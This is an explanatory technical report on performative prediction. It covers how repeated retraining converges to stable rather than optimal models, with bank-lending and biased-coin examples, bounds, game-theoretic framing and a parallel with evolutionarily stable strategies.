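# Performative prediction: what repeated retraining converges to, and whether it optimizes anything

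## How a deployed model changes its own data

Performative prediction is prediction in which deploying a model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. When a navigation app shows one road as the fastest, drivers crowd onto it and slow it down. A video at the top of a recommendation list gets clicks partly because it is at the top. Such a forecast can make itself true or false, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A forecast that a patient is likely to die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon return can prompt extra follow-up care that keeps the patient out of the hospital. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where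 it refers to statements such as "I promise" that perform an act instead of describing something.

Organisations cope with changing data by retraining. They collect new data, fit a new model, deploy it and start again. If the deployed model changes the data, it also affects what the next model is trained on. The theory of performative prediction studies how this feedback loop behaves.

### A bank and its default forecast

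The standard example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the field when it was first released in 2020. A bank has records of past borrowers' finances and whether they repaid their loans. It fits a model to these records to forecast the probability of default, then charges new applicants a higher interest rate if they look risky. The higher payments cause some people to default who would have managed at the old rate. The bank adds these defaults to its records and fits its next model to them.

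As a hypothetical example, suppose a group of applicants look identical on paper, so the model gives them all the same forecast. At the bank's old flat interest rate, 8 percent of them defaulted, so the first model forecasts 8 percent. Suppose also that once the bank prices loans by its forecast, the default rate is 5 percentage points plus half the forecast. A forecast of 8 percent then leads to a default rate of 9 percent. The bank retrains, forecasts 9 percent, charges more and sees 9.5 percent default. Each model fits the data it was trained on but underestimates the default rate that follows from its own forecast.

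Kehrenberg and colleagues add that, apart from the effect of the interest burden, customers may change the features the model reads, such as their payment patterns, which breaks the correlations the bank found in its old records. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) simulates selection in lending. If safer borrowers are more sensitive to price, high rates drive them away, and the remaining borrowers are riskier on average even though nobody's repayment behaviour has changed.

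How strongly interest rates affect default in real markets is an open empirical question, and experiments have given different results. In a trial summarized by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, higher rates lowered repayment, and clients offered more than the standard rate for their risk category were 36 percent less likely to apply. *The Difficulties of Financial Inclusion via Large Banks* (Castellanos et al., 2019) describes a much larger experiment, in which a bank in Mexico randomly assigned 162,000 existing credit card borrowers to annual rates between 15 and 45 percent for 26 months. Even these large differences had only a weak effect on default. Because the borrowers already held the card, the result is evidence about the burden of the rate, but hardly any about its effect on who applies. In the general theory, the strength of the response is a quantity that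 varies from case to case.

### Loss and risk on fixed data

Let z be one record, made up of a borrower's features x and the outcome y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on the record z. Squared loss, for example, is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so an 8 percent forecast of default gives a loss of 0.0064 if the borrower repays and 0.8464 if the borrower defaults.

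The risk of a model is its expected loss, the average over the whole distribution D of records:

Risk(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z follows D.

Ordinary supervised learning looks for the θ with the lowest risk. A real bank has only a sample from D, so it minimizes the average loss on that sample. The simplest versions of the theory assume so much data that this average equals the risk. With squared loss and a group of applicants who look identical, the lowest-risk forecast is the group's true default rate. In this setting, D doesn't depend on the model. The same people apply and repay in the same way whichever model the bank picks, so it can compare a hundred candidate models on one set of old loans and trust the ranking.

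### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo and colleagues replaced the single distribution D with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of records that results from deploying the model θ. Other authors call this a decision-dependent distribution. The map does not specify a mechanism, so it can cover costlier loans, departing customers and doctored applications, and both features and outcomes may shift. In the made-up example, D(θ) is a population in which a share 0.05 + 0.5θ defaults. The bank does not normally know the map and sees only data from D(θ) for the model θ it is currently running.

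Risk now involves two models, since one produces the data and another may face them. The decoupled risk keeps the two apart:

DPR(θ, θ') = E[ℓ(z; θ')], where z follows D(θ).

In plain terms: deploy θ, collect the data, and ask how θ' would have done on them. A bank computes something like this whenever it tries out a candidate model on last year's loans. The performative risk is the special case in which the two models are the same:

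PR(θ) = DPR(θ, θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z follows D(θ).

This is the loss the bank incurs if it deploys θ and the data changes in response. In their notation, Perdomo and colleagues put the model that produces the data first, as above, while *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) puts it second.

The made-up bank shows that decoupled risk can fall while performative risk rises. The first model, which forecasts 8 percent, has a performative risk of 0.0820. On the data that this model produced, a forecast of 9 percent has a decoupled risk of 0.0819, the lowest possible, so the bank switches. The default rate then climbs to 9.5 percent, and the new model's performative risk is 0.0860. The switch would have looked like an improvement in any test the bank could have run on its records, but it raised the bank's loss. Most of the increase occurs because individual defaults are harder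 to predict in a group where 9.5 percent of borrowers default than in one where 9 percent do, and has nothing to do with the accuracy of the forecast.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title as the founding paper, use this split to distinguish two ways of lowering performative risk, learning and steering. Learning means fitting present conditions better, and steering means moving the data to where a low loss is easier to reach. In the example, the bank gained 0.0001 by learning and lost 0.0041 by unintentionally steering the data in the wrong direction.

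### Two ways to retrain

Repeated risk minimization is the idealized form of what the bank has been doing. At each round it takes the data from the last deployed model and finds the exact best fit to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ' that minimizes DPR(θₜ, θ').

The second procedure, repeated gradient descent, is cheaper. At each round it takes a single step downhill on the current data:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (the gradient of DPR(θₜ, θ') with respect to θ', at θ' = θₜ).

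Here η is a fixed step size. If a step leads outside the set of permitted models, the procedure moves to the nearest permitted one. From a forecast of 8 percent, repeated risk minimization moves to 9 percent. Repeated gradient descent with η = 0.25 moves half that distance, to 8.5 percent, before the bank deploys again and the data shift.

Both procedures treat the current data as given. The performative risk depends on θ through both the loss and the distribution, so its gradient has two parts. Repeated gradient descent follows only the part from the loss. It omits the part from the distribution because that part depends on how borrowers would respond to a slightly different model, which data from one deployment do not show.

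### No memory and no outside drift

The basic framework assumes that the distribution map is fixed. If the bank deploys the same model today and again in five years, it gets the same distribution both times, regardless of what it deployed in between. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an environment that responds to each model as if it were the first. In reality, a borrower who defaulted under an earlier model still has the default on file, and later work lets the environment's response depend on past deployments. But the assumption makes the analysis much simpler, because without it PR(θ) would depend on the whole history of deployments and not just on θ.

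It also excludes all changes that the model did not cause. A recession raises defaults whichever model a bank uses, and an ageing population changes a hospital's patients whichever model the hospital uses. Machine learning researchers use the term concept drift for changes over time in the process that generates the data, whatever the cause, and Fybish and Susnjak classify model-induced change as a subtype. Perdomo and colleagues deliberately restricted themselves to that subtype. They observed that researchers studying drift in general had struggled to agree on an objective, whereas each model has a well-defined risk if the deployed model alone determines the data.

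Most real deployments mix the two, and Lee and Zrnic write the mixture down. At round t the data follow

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that no model influences and αₜ, between 0 and 1, is its share of the data. At αₜ = 0 this is the basic framework, and at αₜ = 1 all change comes from outside. The practical difficulty is that a bank which forecast 8 percent and sees 9 cannot tell from those two numbers whether its own interest rates or the economy caused the rise. The difference matters for what it should do next. Under a recession that has levelled off, one round of retraining fixes the forecast. Under performative feedback the retrained model shifts the data again.

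### From published forecasts to the distribution map

Economists had met the problem almost a century earlier. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasting was impossible in general because an authoritative forecast would prompt activity that changed the outcome. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. Two formal replies to the pessimists appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* dealt with market prices, and Herbert Simon's reply dealt with election forecasts that sway voters.

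In their argument, ŷ is the published forecast of some quantity between 0 and 1, and R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows publication. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. At ŷ = 0 the outcome cannot lie below the forecast, and at ŷ = 1 it cannot lie above it. If R is continuous, the outcome must therefore equal the forecast for at least one ŷ from 0 to 1. (For several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same conclusion.) For the made-up bank, the self-consistent forecast is 10 percent, since 5 plus half of 10 is 10. Without continuity, there may be no forecast that comes true. For example, none does if the outcome is 1 for every forecast below one half and 0 for every other forecast.

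The theorem is less useful in practice than it seems. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that a forecaster who wants to publish the right number has to know R, which requires knowing how far the audience will believe the forecast. The 1954 papers proved that a self-consistent forecast exists but gave no efficient way to find one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, supplied a method by which a forecaster who may randomize can efficiently learn a rule whose forecasts match outcomes on average, even where R jumps.

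Computer scientists came to the subject by studying people who game a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the example of a school that admits students partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success well until parents fill an attic with unread books. The paper models this as a game with two moves. First, a player called Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects inputs. Then a player called Contestant, who sees the classifier, may alter the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so a Contestant facing rejection alters the input whenever some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach. Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, so it has to plan for this response. Hardt and colleagues looked for Jury's best single move. They did not study what happens if Jury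 ignores the gaming, retrains on the altered inputs and publishes again.

Perdomo and colleagues studied that repeated version but replaced its specific assumptions about costs and incentives with the more general distribution map, which includes them as a special case. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list how the result differs from the economics of the 1950s. The older work studied one central forecast of an aggregate, while a machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and that prediction can change the person's features as well as the outcome. Machine learning models also come from a limited family, which may contain no model that predicts perfectly even before anyone reacts.

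Repeated retraining may settle on a model that further retraining leaves unchanged (a stable model), but this need not be the model with the lowest performative risk (an optimal one). Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining does settle if the loss is well-behaved and the data respond weakly enough to the model. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers what happens when the data respond strongly to be unresolved, and offers an answer for cases where part of the outcome does not depend on the model.

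The other question is whether repeated retraining optimizes anything. Ordinary training reduces one fixed function step by step. The bank minimizes a different function in every round because each deployment changes the data, and in the made-up example its performative risk rises each time. Some other fixed quantity might still improve with every step. Biologists ask the same two questions about a population that alters the environment in which selection acts on its successors, and they had a theory of evolutionarily stable strategies decades before anyone defined a distribution map.

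## Stable models and optimal models

If the made-up bank keeps retraining, its forecasts approach 10 percent, the self-consistent value at which retraining returns the same model. But the bank's performative risk there is 0.090, and every lower forecast has a lower risk. The risk is lowest, at 0.050, when the bank forecasts that nobody defaults. The cheap loans that follow would lower the default rate to 5 percent, and a forecast of zero does better on that group than a forecast of 10 percent does on a group where 10 percent default.

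Perdomo and colleagues defined stable and optimal models using the decoupled risk DPR(θ, θ'), the loss of model θ' on the data that deploying θ produces. A model θ_PS is performatively stable if no candidate does better on the data that θ_PS produces:

DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) ≤ DPR(θ_PS, θ') for every candidate θ'.

A model θ_PO is performatively optimal if no candidate does better when each faces its own data:

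DPR(θ_PO, θ_PO) ≤ DPR(θ', θ') for every candidate θ'.

To test whether a model is stable, we compare it with other models on the data that result from deploying it, while to test whether it is optimal, we compare each model on the data that would result from deploying that model. If the data do not depend on the model, the two tests are the same, and the stable and optimal models are both the ordinary best fit. If the data do depend on the model, an optimal model's performative risk is still never higher than a stable model's, because the optimal model minimizes performative risk over all models, including stable ones.

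### The coin

The standard worked example, also from Perdomo and colleagues, is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Before each toss a forecaster sees a feature X, which is either +1 or −1. The coin then lands heads with probability

1/2 + (μ + εθ)X,

while the model's forecast of heads is

1/2 + θX.

Here μ is how strongly the coin depends on X when the forecast has no effect, and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the coin in the direction it predicts. In this example, μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25, and θ ranges from 0 to 0.5, which keeps every forecast between 0 and 1. If the forecast is always 50 percent (θ = 0), the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time after X = +1 and 30 percent after X = −1. Increasing θ moves both percentages further from 50.

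The loss is squared. If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected squared loss is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The term p(1 − p) is the noise in the event itself, which even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid. The term (p − f)² is the cost of getting the probability wrong. For the coin this gives

DPR(θ, θ') = 1/4 − (μ + εθ)² + (θ' − μ − εθ)²,

and setting θ' equal to θ gives the performative risk:

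PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ².

The formulas are the same for X = +1 and X = −1, so it does not matter how often each occurs.

A forecaster who ignores feedback fits the model to old tosses, made when no forecast affected the coin, and gets θ = μ = 0.2. Once this model is in use, the best fit to the new tosses is μ + εθ, which is 0.25. Further retraining gives 0.2625 and then about 0.2656. Retraining converges to the point where θ = μ + εθ, so the stable model is μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.267. The optimal model, which minimizes the parabola PR(θ), is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.4.

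| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = +1 | Actual frequency of heads | Noise | Squared error | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores feedback | 0.2 | 70% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.0025 | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 | 0 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.4 | 90% | 80% | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.170 |

A second table gives the decoupled risk of each model on each model's data. Each row is one deployment, and the diagonal entries give each model's risk on its own data.

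| Deployed model | Loss of θ' = 0.2 | Loss of θ' = 0.267 | Loss of θ' = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.2 | 0.190 | 0.188 | 0.210 |
| θ = 0.267 | 0.183 | 0.179 | 0.197 |
| θ = 0.4 | 0.170 | 0.161 | 0.170 |

A model is stable if its diagonal entry is the lowest in its row, and optimal if its diagonal entry is the lowest on the diagonal. In the middle row, which uses the stable model's data, the optimal model, 0.4, has a loss of 0.197, against 0.179 for the stable model. A forecaster who had only that data would reject the optimal model.

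Retraining also leads away from the optimal model. On the data that model produces, the best fit is θ = 0.3, with a loss of 0.160 against the optimal model's 0.170. If the forecaster switches to θ = 0.3, the coin becomes less lopsided and the loss rises to 0.175. The next round moves θ to 0.275 and the loss to 0.178, and retraining eventually reaches the stable model, with a loss of 0.179. Perdomo and colleagues showed that for this coin the stable and optimal models are the same only if ε = 0.

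Other problems have an optimal model but no stable one. If the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the forecast reaches one half, for example, no forecast comes true and there is no stable model. Perdomo and colleagues pointed out that an optimal model still exists. Under squared loss, it is a forecast of exactly one half, while retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) uses such a case to distinguish stability from optimality. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that at least one stable model exists if the candidate models form a closed, bounded and convex set, the loss is continuous and convex, and the data shift by a limited amount per unit change in the model. This result does not imply that retraining finds one.

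Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case where every model is stable. The model forecasts θx for a person with feature x, and the person's outcome then follows an exponential distribution with mean θx. The forecasts are right on average for every θ, so retraining never changes the model. But the spread of an exponential distribution grows with its mean, so a larger θ makes outcomes harder to predict, and only θ = 0 is optimal.

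### Why the optimal model overstates

A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other forecast. The stable model of the coin is calibrated: it forecasts 76.7 percent after X = +1, and heads comes up 76.7 percent of the time. Perdomo and colleagues stress that stability calibrates a model to the outcomes that follow from acting on its predictions, whereas ordinary training calibrates it to past outcomes. (Exact calibration also requires a family of models flexible enough to match the true probabilities, as it is here. In a more limited family, the stable model is only the best available fit to its own data.)

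The optimal model is not calibrated. It forecasts a 90 percent chance of heads after X = +1, when heads comes up 80 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance after X = −1, when heads comes up 20 percent of the time. The overstatement lowers the total loss because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024), in *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, a conference tutorial, give a general formula for this trade-off. They split the performative risk into two parts:

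PR(θ) = [PR(θ) − min DPR(θ, φ)] + min DPR(θ, φ),

where each minimum is over all candidates φ. The part in brackets is how much the model loses by not being the best fit to its own data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses this quantity as its measure of how far a model is from being stable. The remaining part is what Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic call the "easiness" of the data: the loss that even the best-fitting model would have on them. For the coin, the two parts are the columns for squared error and noise in the first table.

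A stable model makes the bracketed part zero, whatever level of noise results. The optimal model has a squared error of 0.010, but its noise is 0.019 lower. Some overstatement is bound to reduce the total loss in this example, because the squared error barely rises at first. Moving from the stable forecast of 76.7 percent to 77.7 percent raises the squared error from zero to less than 0.0001 and lowers the noise by about 0.0013. As the error grows, each further step adds more to the squared error relative to the noise it removes, and at θ = 0.4 the two effects of another small step would cancel exactly.

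Optimal models do not always overstate. The bank's optimal forecast is too low, because high forecasts push its default rate towards one half, where defaults are hardest to predict. Miller and colleagues have an example in which the data have a fixed mean of μ and a standard deviation of εθ, so that a larger forecast makes the data more spread out. The stable forecast is the true mean, μ. The optimal forecast is μ/(1 + ε²), which is lower. With μ = 1 and ε = 0.5, for instance, it is 0.8. In each case, the optimal model gives up some accuracy to get more predictable data. (Whether a forecaster ought to do this is a separate matter.)

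Calibration therefore does not guarantee a low loss. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two lines of research that reached the same conclusion. One concerns an AI system whose forecasts influence the events it predicts. For most ways the events could respond, some forecast comes out exactly right, but its score can still be arbitrarily bad.

### Terms that retraining ignores

Suppose someone adds to the loss a term h(z) that depends on the record z but not on the model under evaluation. The decoupled risk becomes

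DPR(θ, θ') + H(θ), where H(θ) = E[h(z)] and z follows D(θ).

When the deployer retrains, θ is already deployed, so H(θ) is the same for every candidate θ'. The added term changes neither the best fit nor the gradient with respect to θ', so repeated risk minimization and repeated gradient descent take the same steps as before and have the same stable models. However, the performative risk becomes PR(θ) + H(θ), and the optimum generally moves because H(θ) varies with θ.

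In ordinary supervised learning, the data distribution is fixed, so a loss term that depends only on the data adds the same constant to every model's expected loss, and textbooks drop it to simplify the algebra. When the deployed model affects the data distribution, the term's expected value can differ between models, so dropping it can change which model is optimal.

The following example was calculated for this report. Let the model be a single number θ, and let the data z have mean 1 + 0.25θ and a variance that does not depend on θ. Let the loss be ½(θ − z)². The best fit to any data is their mean, so each retraining replaces θ with 1 + 0.25θ, and repeated retraining converges to 1/0.75, or about 1.333. The performative risk is ½(0.75θ − 1)² plus half the variance, which is also smallest at θ = 1/0.75, so the stable and optimal models are the same.

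Now expand the square: ½(θ − z)² = ½θ² − zθ + ½z². The last term depends only on the data. Without it, the loss is ½θ² − zθ. The best fit is still the mean, so retraining takes the same steps and the stable model is still 1.333. But the performative risk is now

½θ² − (1 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − θ,

which has its minimum at θ = 2. A larger θ raises the data, and under this loss larger data are an advantage. Under the squared loss, the term ½z² charges for larger data, and in this example the charge exactly cancels the advantage.

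Miller and colleagues use the squared loss and the same loss without its ½z² term in separate examples, on data with mean εθ. Retraining multiplies θ by ε each time under either loss, so for ε between ½ and 1, θ shrinks towards the stable model at zero. In this range, the stable model has the lowest performative risk of all models under the squared loss but the highest under the other.

The same can be done in the coin example by adding a penalty k to the forecaster's loss whenever the coin lands on the side that X favours, which happens with probability 0.7 + 0.25θ. The penalty doesn't depend on the forecast for that toss, so retraining still converges to θ = 0.267, but the optimal model moves to θ = 0.4 − 0.25k. When k = 0.8, the optimal model is θ = 0.2, the model that ignores feedback.

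Retraining that only compares candidate models on the current data cannot find the optimal model for every loss. Changing the loss by a term that depends only on the data doesn't affect how such a procedure behaves, but it can change which model is optimal.

Loss terms that depend only on the data can also be useful. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic note that a deployer who wants to improve people's outcomes, not just predict them, can subtract from the usual loss a term that grows with the outcome. Models that lead to better outcomes then have lower performative risk, other things equal. In the extreme case, the loss is the outcome y alone. The performative risk is then the average outcome, which may vary a great deal between models, but every model is stable because all models have the same loss on the fixed data used for retraining.

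### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved a bound on the distance between any stable model and any optimal model:

‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

The left side is the straight-line distance between the two sets of parameters. On the right:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they produce are at most εd apart in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
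- L_z is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the record z.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. It guarantees that a model at distance d from the best fit has an expected loss at least γd²/2 above the minimum.

To prove the bound, let d be the distance between the stable and optimal models. The stable model fits its own data best, so the optimal model's loss on that data is higher than the stable model's by at least γd²/2. The optimal model's loss on the stable model's data is also at most L_zεd higher than its loss on its own data, because the two distributions are at most εd apart. Since the optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, the first difference cannot be larger than the second. So γd²/2 ≤ L_zεd, and dividing by γd/2 gives d ≤ 2L_zε/γ.

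For the coin, γ is 2, ε is 0.25 and L_z is 1, so the bound is 0.25. The actual distance is 0.133. The bound is correct but loose, because the whole range of models is 0.5 wide.

In other cases the bound gives no information. Take the loss ½θ² − zθ again, with data that always equal 0.75θ and models ranging from −10 to 10, a special case of an example by Miller and colleagues. Here L_z is 10 and γ is 1, so the bound is 15, but no model is more than 10 away from the stable model at zero. The performative risk is −0.25θ², so the stable model has a risk of 0, the highest possible, while the models at the two ends have a risk of −25. A wider range of models would make this gap in risk larger.

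The bound also applies to parameters rather than performative risk, and a small change in parameters can change the loss a lot if the loss is steep. To bound performative risk, Perdomo and colleagues needed another constant, L_θ, the most that the loss can change per unit change in the parameters. The stable model's performative risk is then at most 2L_zε(L_θ + L_zε)/γ above the optimum. Better retraining software does not help close this gap. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) proves a similar bound for models trained to withstand errors in the data distribution, and describes the distance between the stable and optimal models as a property of the problem that no choice of algorithm changes.

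A convex loss also doesn't guarantee a convex performative risk. The coin's loss curves upwards in θ by the same amount however strong the feedback is, but its performative risk contains the term (1 − 2ε)θ², which curves downwards once ε is above one half. Perdomo and colleagues used a variant of the coin to prove that the performative risk can be concave, shaped like a hill instead of a bowl, even when the feedback is weak enough for retraining to converge.

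Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic give a simple version with μ = 0, so that X is related to the outcome only if the forecasts depend on X. For any ε below 1, retraining converges to θ = 0, which forecasts 50 percent every time. The coin is then fair, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the loss is 0.25. With ε = 0.8, this is the highest loss of any model. A forecaster who sets θ = 0.5 instead forecasts heads with certainty after X = +1 and tails with certainty after X = −1. The coin then matches the forecast 90 percent of the time, and the loss is 0.10.

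### Moving first

Game theory offers another way to understand the difference between stable and optimal models. *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (2022) treats performative prediction as a game in which a decision-maker deploys a model and a population reacts to it. The decision-maker's best choice depends on whether it anticipates that reaction.

In a Stackelberg game, which comes from the economics of competing firms, a leader moves first and followers respond after seeing its move. For example, a firm might commit to a level of production, and its rivals then choose theirs. The leader knows how the followers will decide, so it can work out their response to each of its options and pick the option that leaves it best off. A deployer that chooses a model this way is minimizing performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues observed that in strategic classification,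 where people alter their features to get a better result from a classifier, the leader's Stackelberg solution is exactly the performatively optimal model.

They also simulated a bank that scores loan applicants on ten features, three of which the applicants can alter. In a simplified version with one feature, an applicant whose true feature is x can present x' instead, at a cost of (x' − x)²/(2ε), and wants a low predicted risk of default, which means a low θx'. The applicant's best choice is x' = x − εθ, so every applicant shifts the feature by the same amount. The sensitivity ε is large when the feature is easy to fake. A bank that acts as a Stackelberg leader allows for this shift when it chooses θ. A bank that only retrains treats the shifted features as fixed and fits a model to them, and the applicants then shift again.

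If that process settles, the applicants have responded as well as they can to the model, and the model is the best fit to their responses. This mutual best response, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, is performative stability. The comparison is looser when what is being predicted has no goal. In the coin example, only the forecaster can be said to make a best response.

The game also explains why an optimal model is hard to keep. A Stackelberg leader has an advantage only if it sticks to its move after the followers respond. In the coin example, the leader's move is θ = 0.4. The best fit to the resulting data is 0.3, and a forecaster who switches to 0.3 starts moving back to the stable model. To keep an optimal model, a deployer has to stop retraining it in the usual way, even though its own data will keep indicating that the model is miscalibrated.

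### What one deployment reveals

A deployer can check whether a model is stable without deploying another, using only the data the model produces. In the procedure Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, the deployer collects data under current conditions, finds the model that fits them best, and checks whether the deployed model does as well. The difference in loss is the bracketed part of the performative risk above. If the coin's forecaster deploys 0.2, the best fit to the new tosses is 0.25 and the difference in loss is 0.0025, so the model is not stable. With a finite sample, the result is an estimate.

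Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that contradicts their beliefs. The data a stable model produces never count against it, but they contain no evidence about how other models would do after deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that to certify a model as optimal, the deployer has to compare its performative risk with that of every other candidate, measuring each risk on data that only that candidate would produce.

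A forecaster cannot tell whether a stable model is optimal by collecting more data from the same deployment. Suppose the forecaster deploys the stable model, θ = 0.267, and sees heads 76.7 percent of the time after X = +1. The coin from the example would produce these data, but so would a coin with μ = 0.267 and ε = 0, which does not respond to forecasts. Switching to θ = 0.4 would lower the loss from 0.179 to 0.170 for the coin that responds, but would raise it to 0.197 for the other coin, for which the stable model is already optimal.

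Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic make the same point about house prices. If the property website Zillow never changed its pricing algorithm, nobody could tell from the sales data whether its estimates influence prices. The forecaster likewise has to deploy a different model to tell the two coins apart. Under θ = 0.4, the coin that responds lands heads 80 percent of the time after X = +1, while the other still lands heads 76.7 percent of the time.

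## The match with evolutionarily stable strategies

Natural selection, like retraining, compares alternatives under conditions that the current winner has created. For example, tall plants leave little light near the ground, so a new variety has to succeed in their shade, however well it would have grown in the open. Biologists typically analyse this feedback by looking for an evolutionarily stable strategy, which has almost exactly the same definition as a performatively stable model.

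In their terms, the type that makes up the population is the resident, and a rare new type is a mutant. The environment is everything outside an individual that affects its survival and reproduction, including other members of its own species. Let ρ(Y | E) be the long-run growth rate, per individual, of type Y in environment E. Let E(X) be the environment that results once a population of type X has settled into its long-run pattern. Gyllenberg, Metz and Service (2011), in *When do optimisation arguments make evolutionary sense?*, define the invasion fitness of a mutant Y among residents X as

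s_X(Y) = ρ(Y | E(X)).

A mutant with positive invasion fitness can spread, though it may die out by chance while rare, and one with negative invasion fitness disappears. The formula leaves out the mutant's effect on the environment because a few individuals in a large population barely change it. Similarly, a candidate model has no effect on its test data, because the deployer collected those data while another model was running.

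An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once the whole population plays it. "Strategy" here means any inherited trait, such as height or root mass, and implies no thought. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept in 1973 to explain why animals often fight with restraint, even though the most aggressive ones beat the peaceful ones. Skyrms recounts this history in *Evolution*, a chapter of *Signals*.

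### One calculation in two vocabularies

A resident population neither dies out nor grows forever, so its long-run growth rate in its own environment is zero. If no mutant can invade a population of type X*, then no mutant has a growth rate above zero there, which means that

ρ(Y | E(X*)) ≤ ρ(X* | E(X*)) for every alternative Y.

Now replace the trait with a model, the environment with the data distribution, and the growth rate with the expected loss times −1, since selection favours high growth and training favours low loss:

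−DPR(θ_PS, θ') ≤ −DPR(θ_PS, θ_PS) for every candidate θ'.

Multiplying both sides by −1 reverses the inequality and gives the definition of a performatively stable model.

Gyllenberg and colleagues set out the usual method for calculating an ESS in three steps, and it also applies here. Let m be the coin's lean, so that it lands heads with probability 1/2 + mX.

| Step | Evolution | Performative prediction | The coin |
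|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For each environment, find the trait with the highest growth rate | For each data distribution, find the model with the lowest risk | For a coin with lean m, the best model is θ = m |
| 2 | For each trait, find the environment it creates as the resident | For each model, find the data it produces | Deploying θ gives a lean of 0.2 + 0.25θ |
| 3 | Find a trait that is best in the environment it creates | Find a model that is best on the data it produces | θ = 0.2 + 0.25θ, so θ = 0.267 |

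The environment E(X) corresponds to the distribution map and comes with a similar assumption. To keep the exposition simple, Gyllenberg and colleagues assume that each resident type leads to only one long-run environment. Without this assumption, the environment could also depend on the population's history, just as data can depend on past deployments.

The counterpart of invasion fitness is how much a candidate θ' reduces the loss on the deployed model's data, DPR(θ, θ) − DPR(θ, θ'). When θ = 0.2 is deployed, the coin's lean is 0.25, and a candidate invades if it is closer to 0.25 than the deployed model is. Every candidate between 0.2 and 0.3 can therefore invade, but the optimal model, θ = 0.4, cannot. When the optimal model is deployed, the lean is 0.3, and any candidate between 0.2 and 0.4 can displace it. θ = 0.267 is the only model that no candidate can displace.

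The two definitions differ slightly when there are ties. Under Maynard Smith and Price's test, a strategy S is evolutionarily stable if it does better against S than any mutant M does. If M does equally well against S, then S must do better against M than M does against itself. Performative stability has no such tie-breaker. For example, if the loss equals the outcome whatever the model predicts, all models tie on any given dataset, so every model is performatively stable but none passes the evolutionary test. Ties for best cannot occur if each dataset has a single best fit, as it does for the coin.

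Gyllenberg and colleagues use the definition to explain a puzzle in biology. Biologists have often predicted traits by maximizing something simple, such as an animal's rate of energy intake, while ignoring the animal's effect on its environment. Despite this basic flaw, the predictions tend to be good, because an ESS has the highest fitness in the environment it creates. A researcher who measures present conditions and works out the best trait for them will therefore often find the trait that is already there. For the same reason, a stable model does well on data collected while it is in use. The biologists' calculation is of little use for predicting what a new fishing policy or a warmer climate would do, because either would change the conditions.

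Dieckmann and Ferrière (2004), in *Adaptive Dynamics and Evolving Biodiversity*, call this a "particular" optimum rather than a universal one. An ESS is the best response to one environment, and a biologist must already know the ESS to know which environment that is.

### Evolution by small steps

Most mutants differ only slightly from their parents, so the direction of evolution depends on whether a slightly larger or smaller trait would have an advantage. The selection gradient measures this. To calculate it, hold the resident x fixed, take the slope of invasion fitness with respect to the mutant's trait y, and evaluate the slope at y = x:

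g(x) = ∂s_x(y)/∂y, at y = x.

If mutations are rare and small, each successful mutant replaces the resident before the next one appears, and evolution is a staircase of tiny replacements. Dieckmann and Ferrière give the smooth curve that approximates this staircase, known as the canonical equation of adaptive dynamics:

dx/dt = ½ × u × v × N(x) × g(x).

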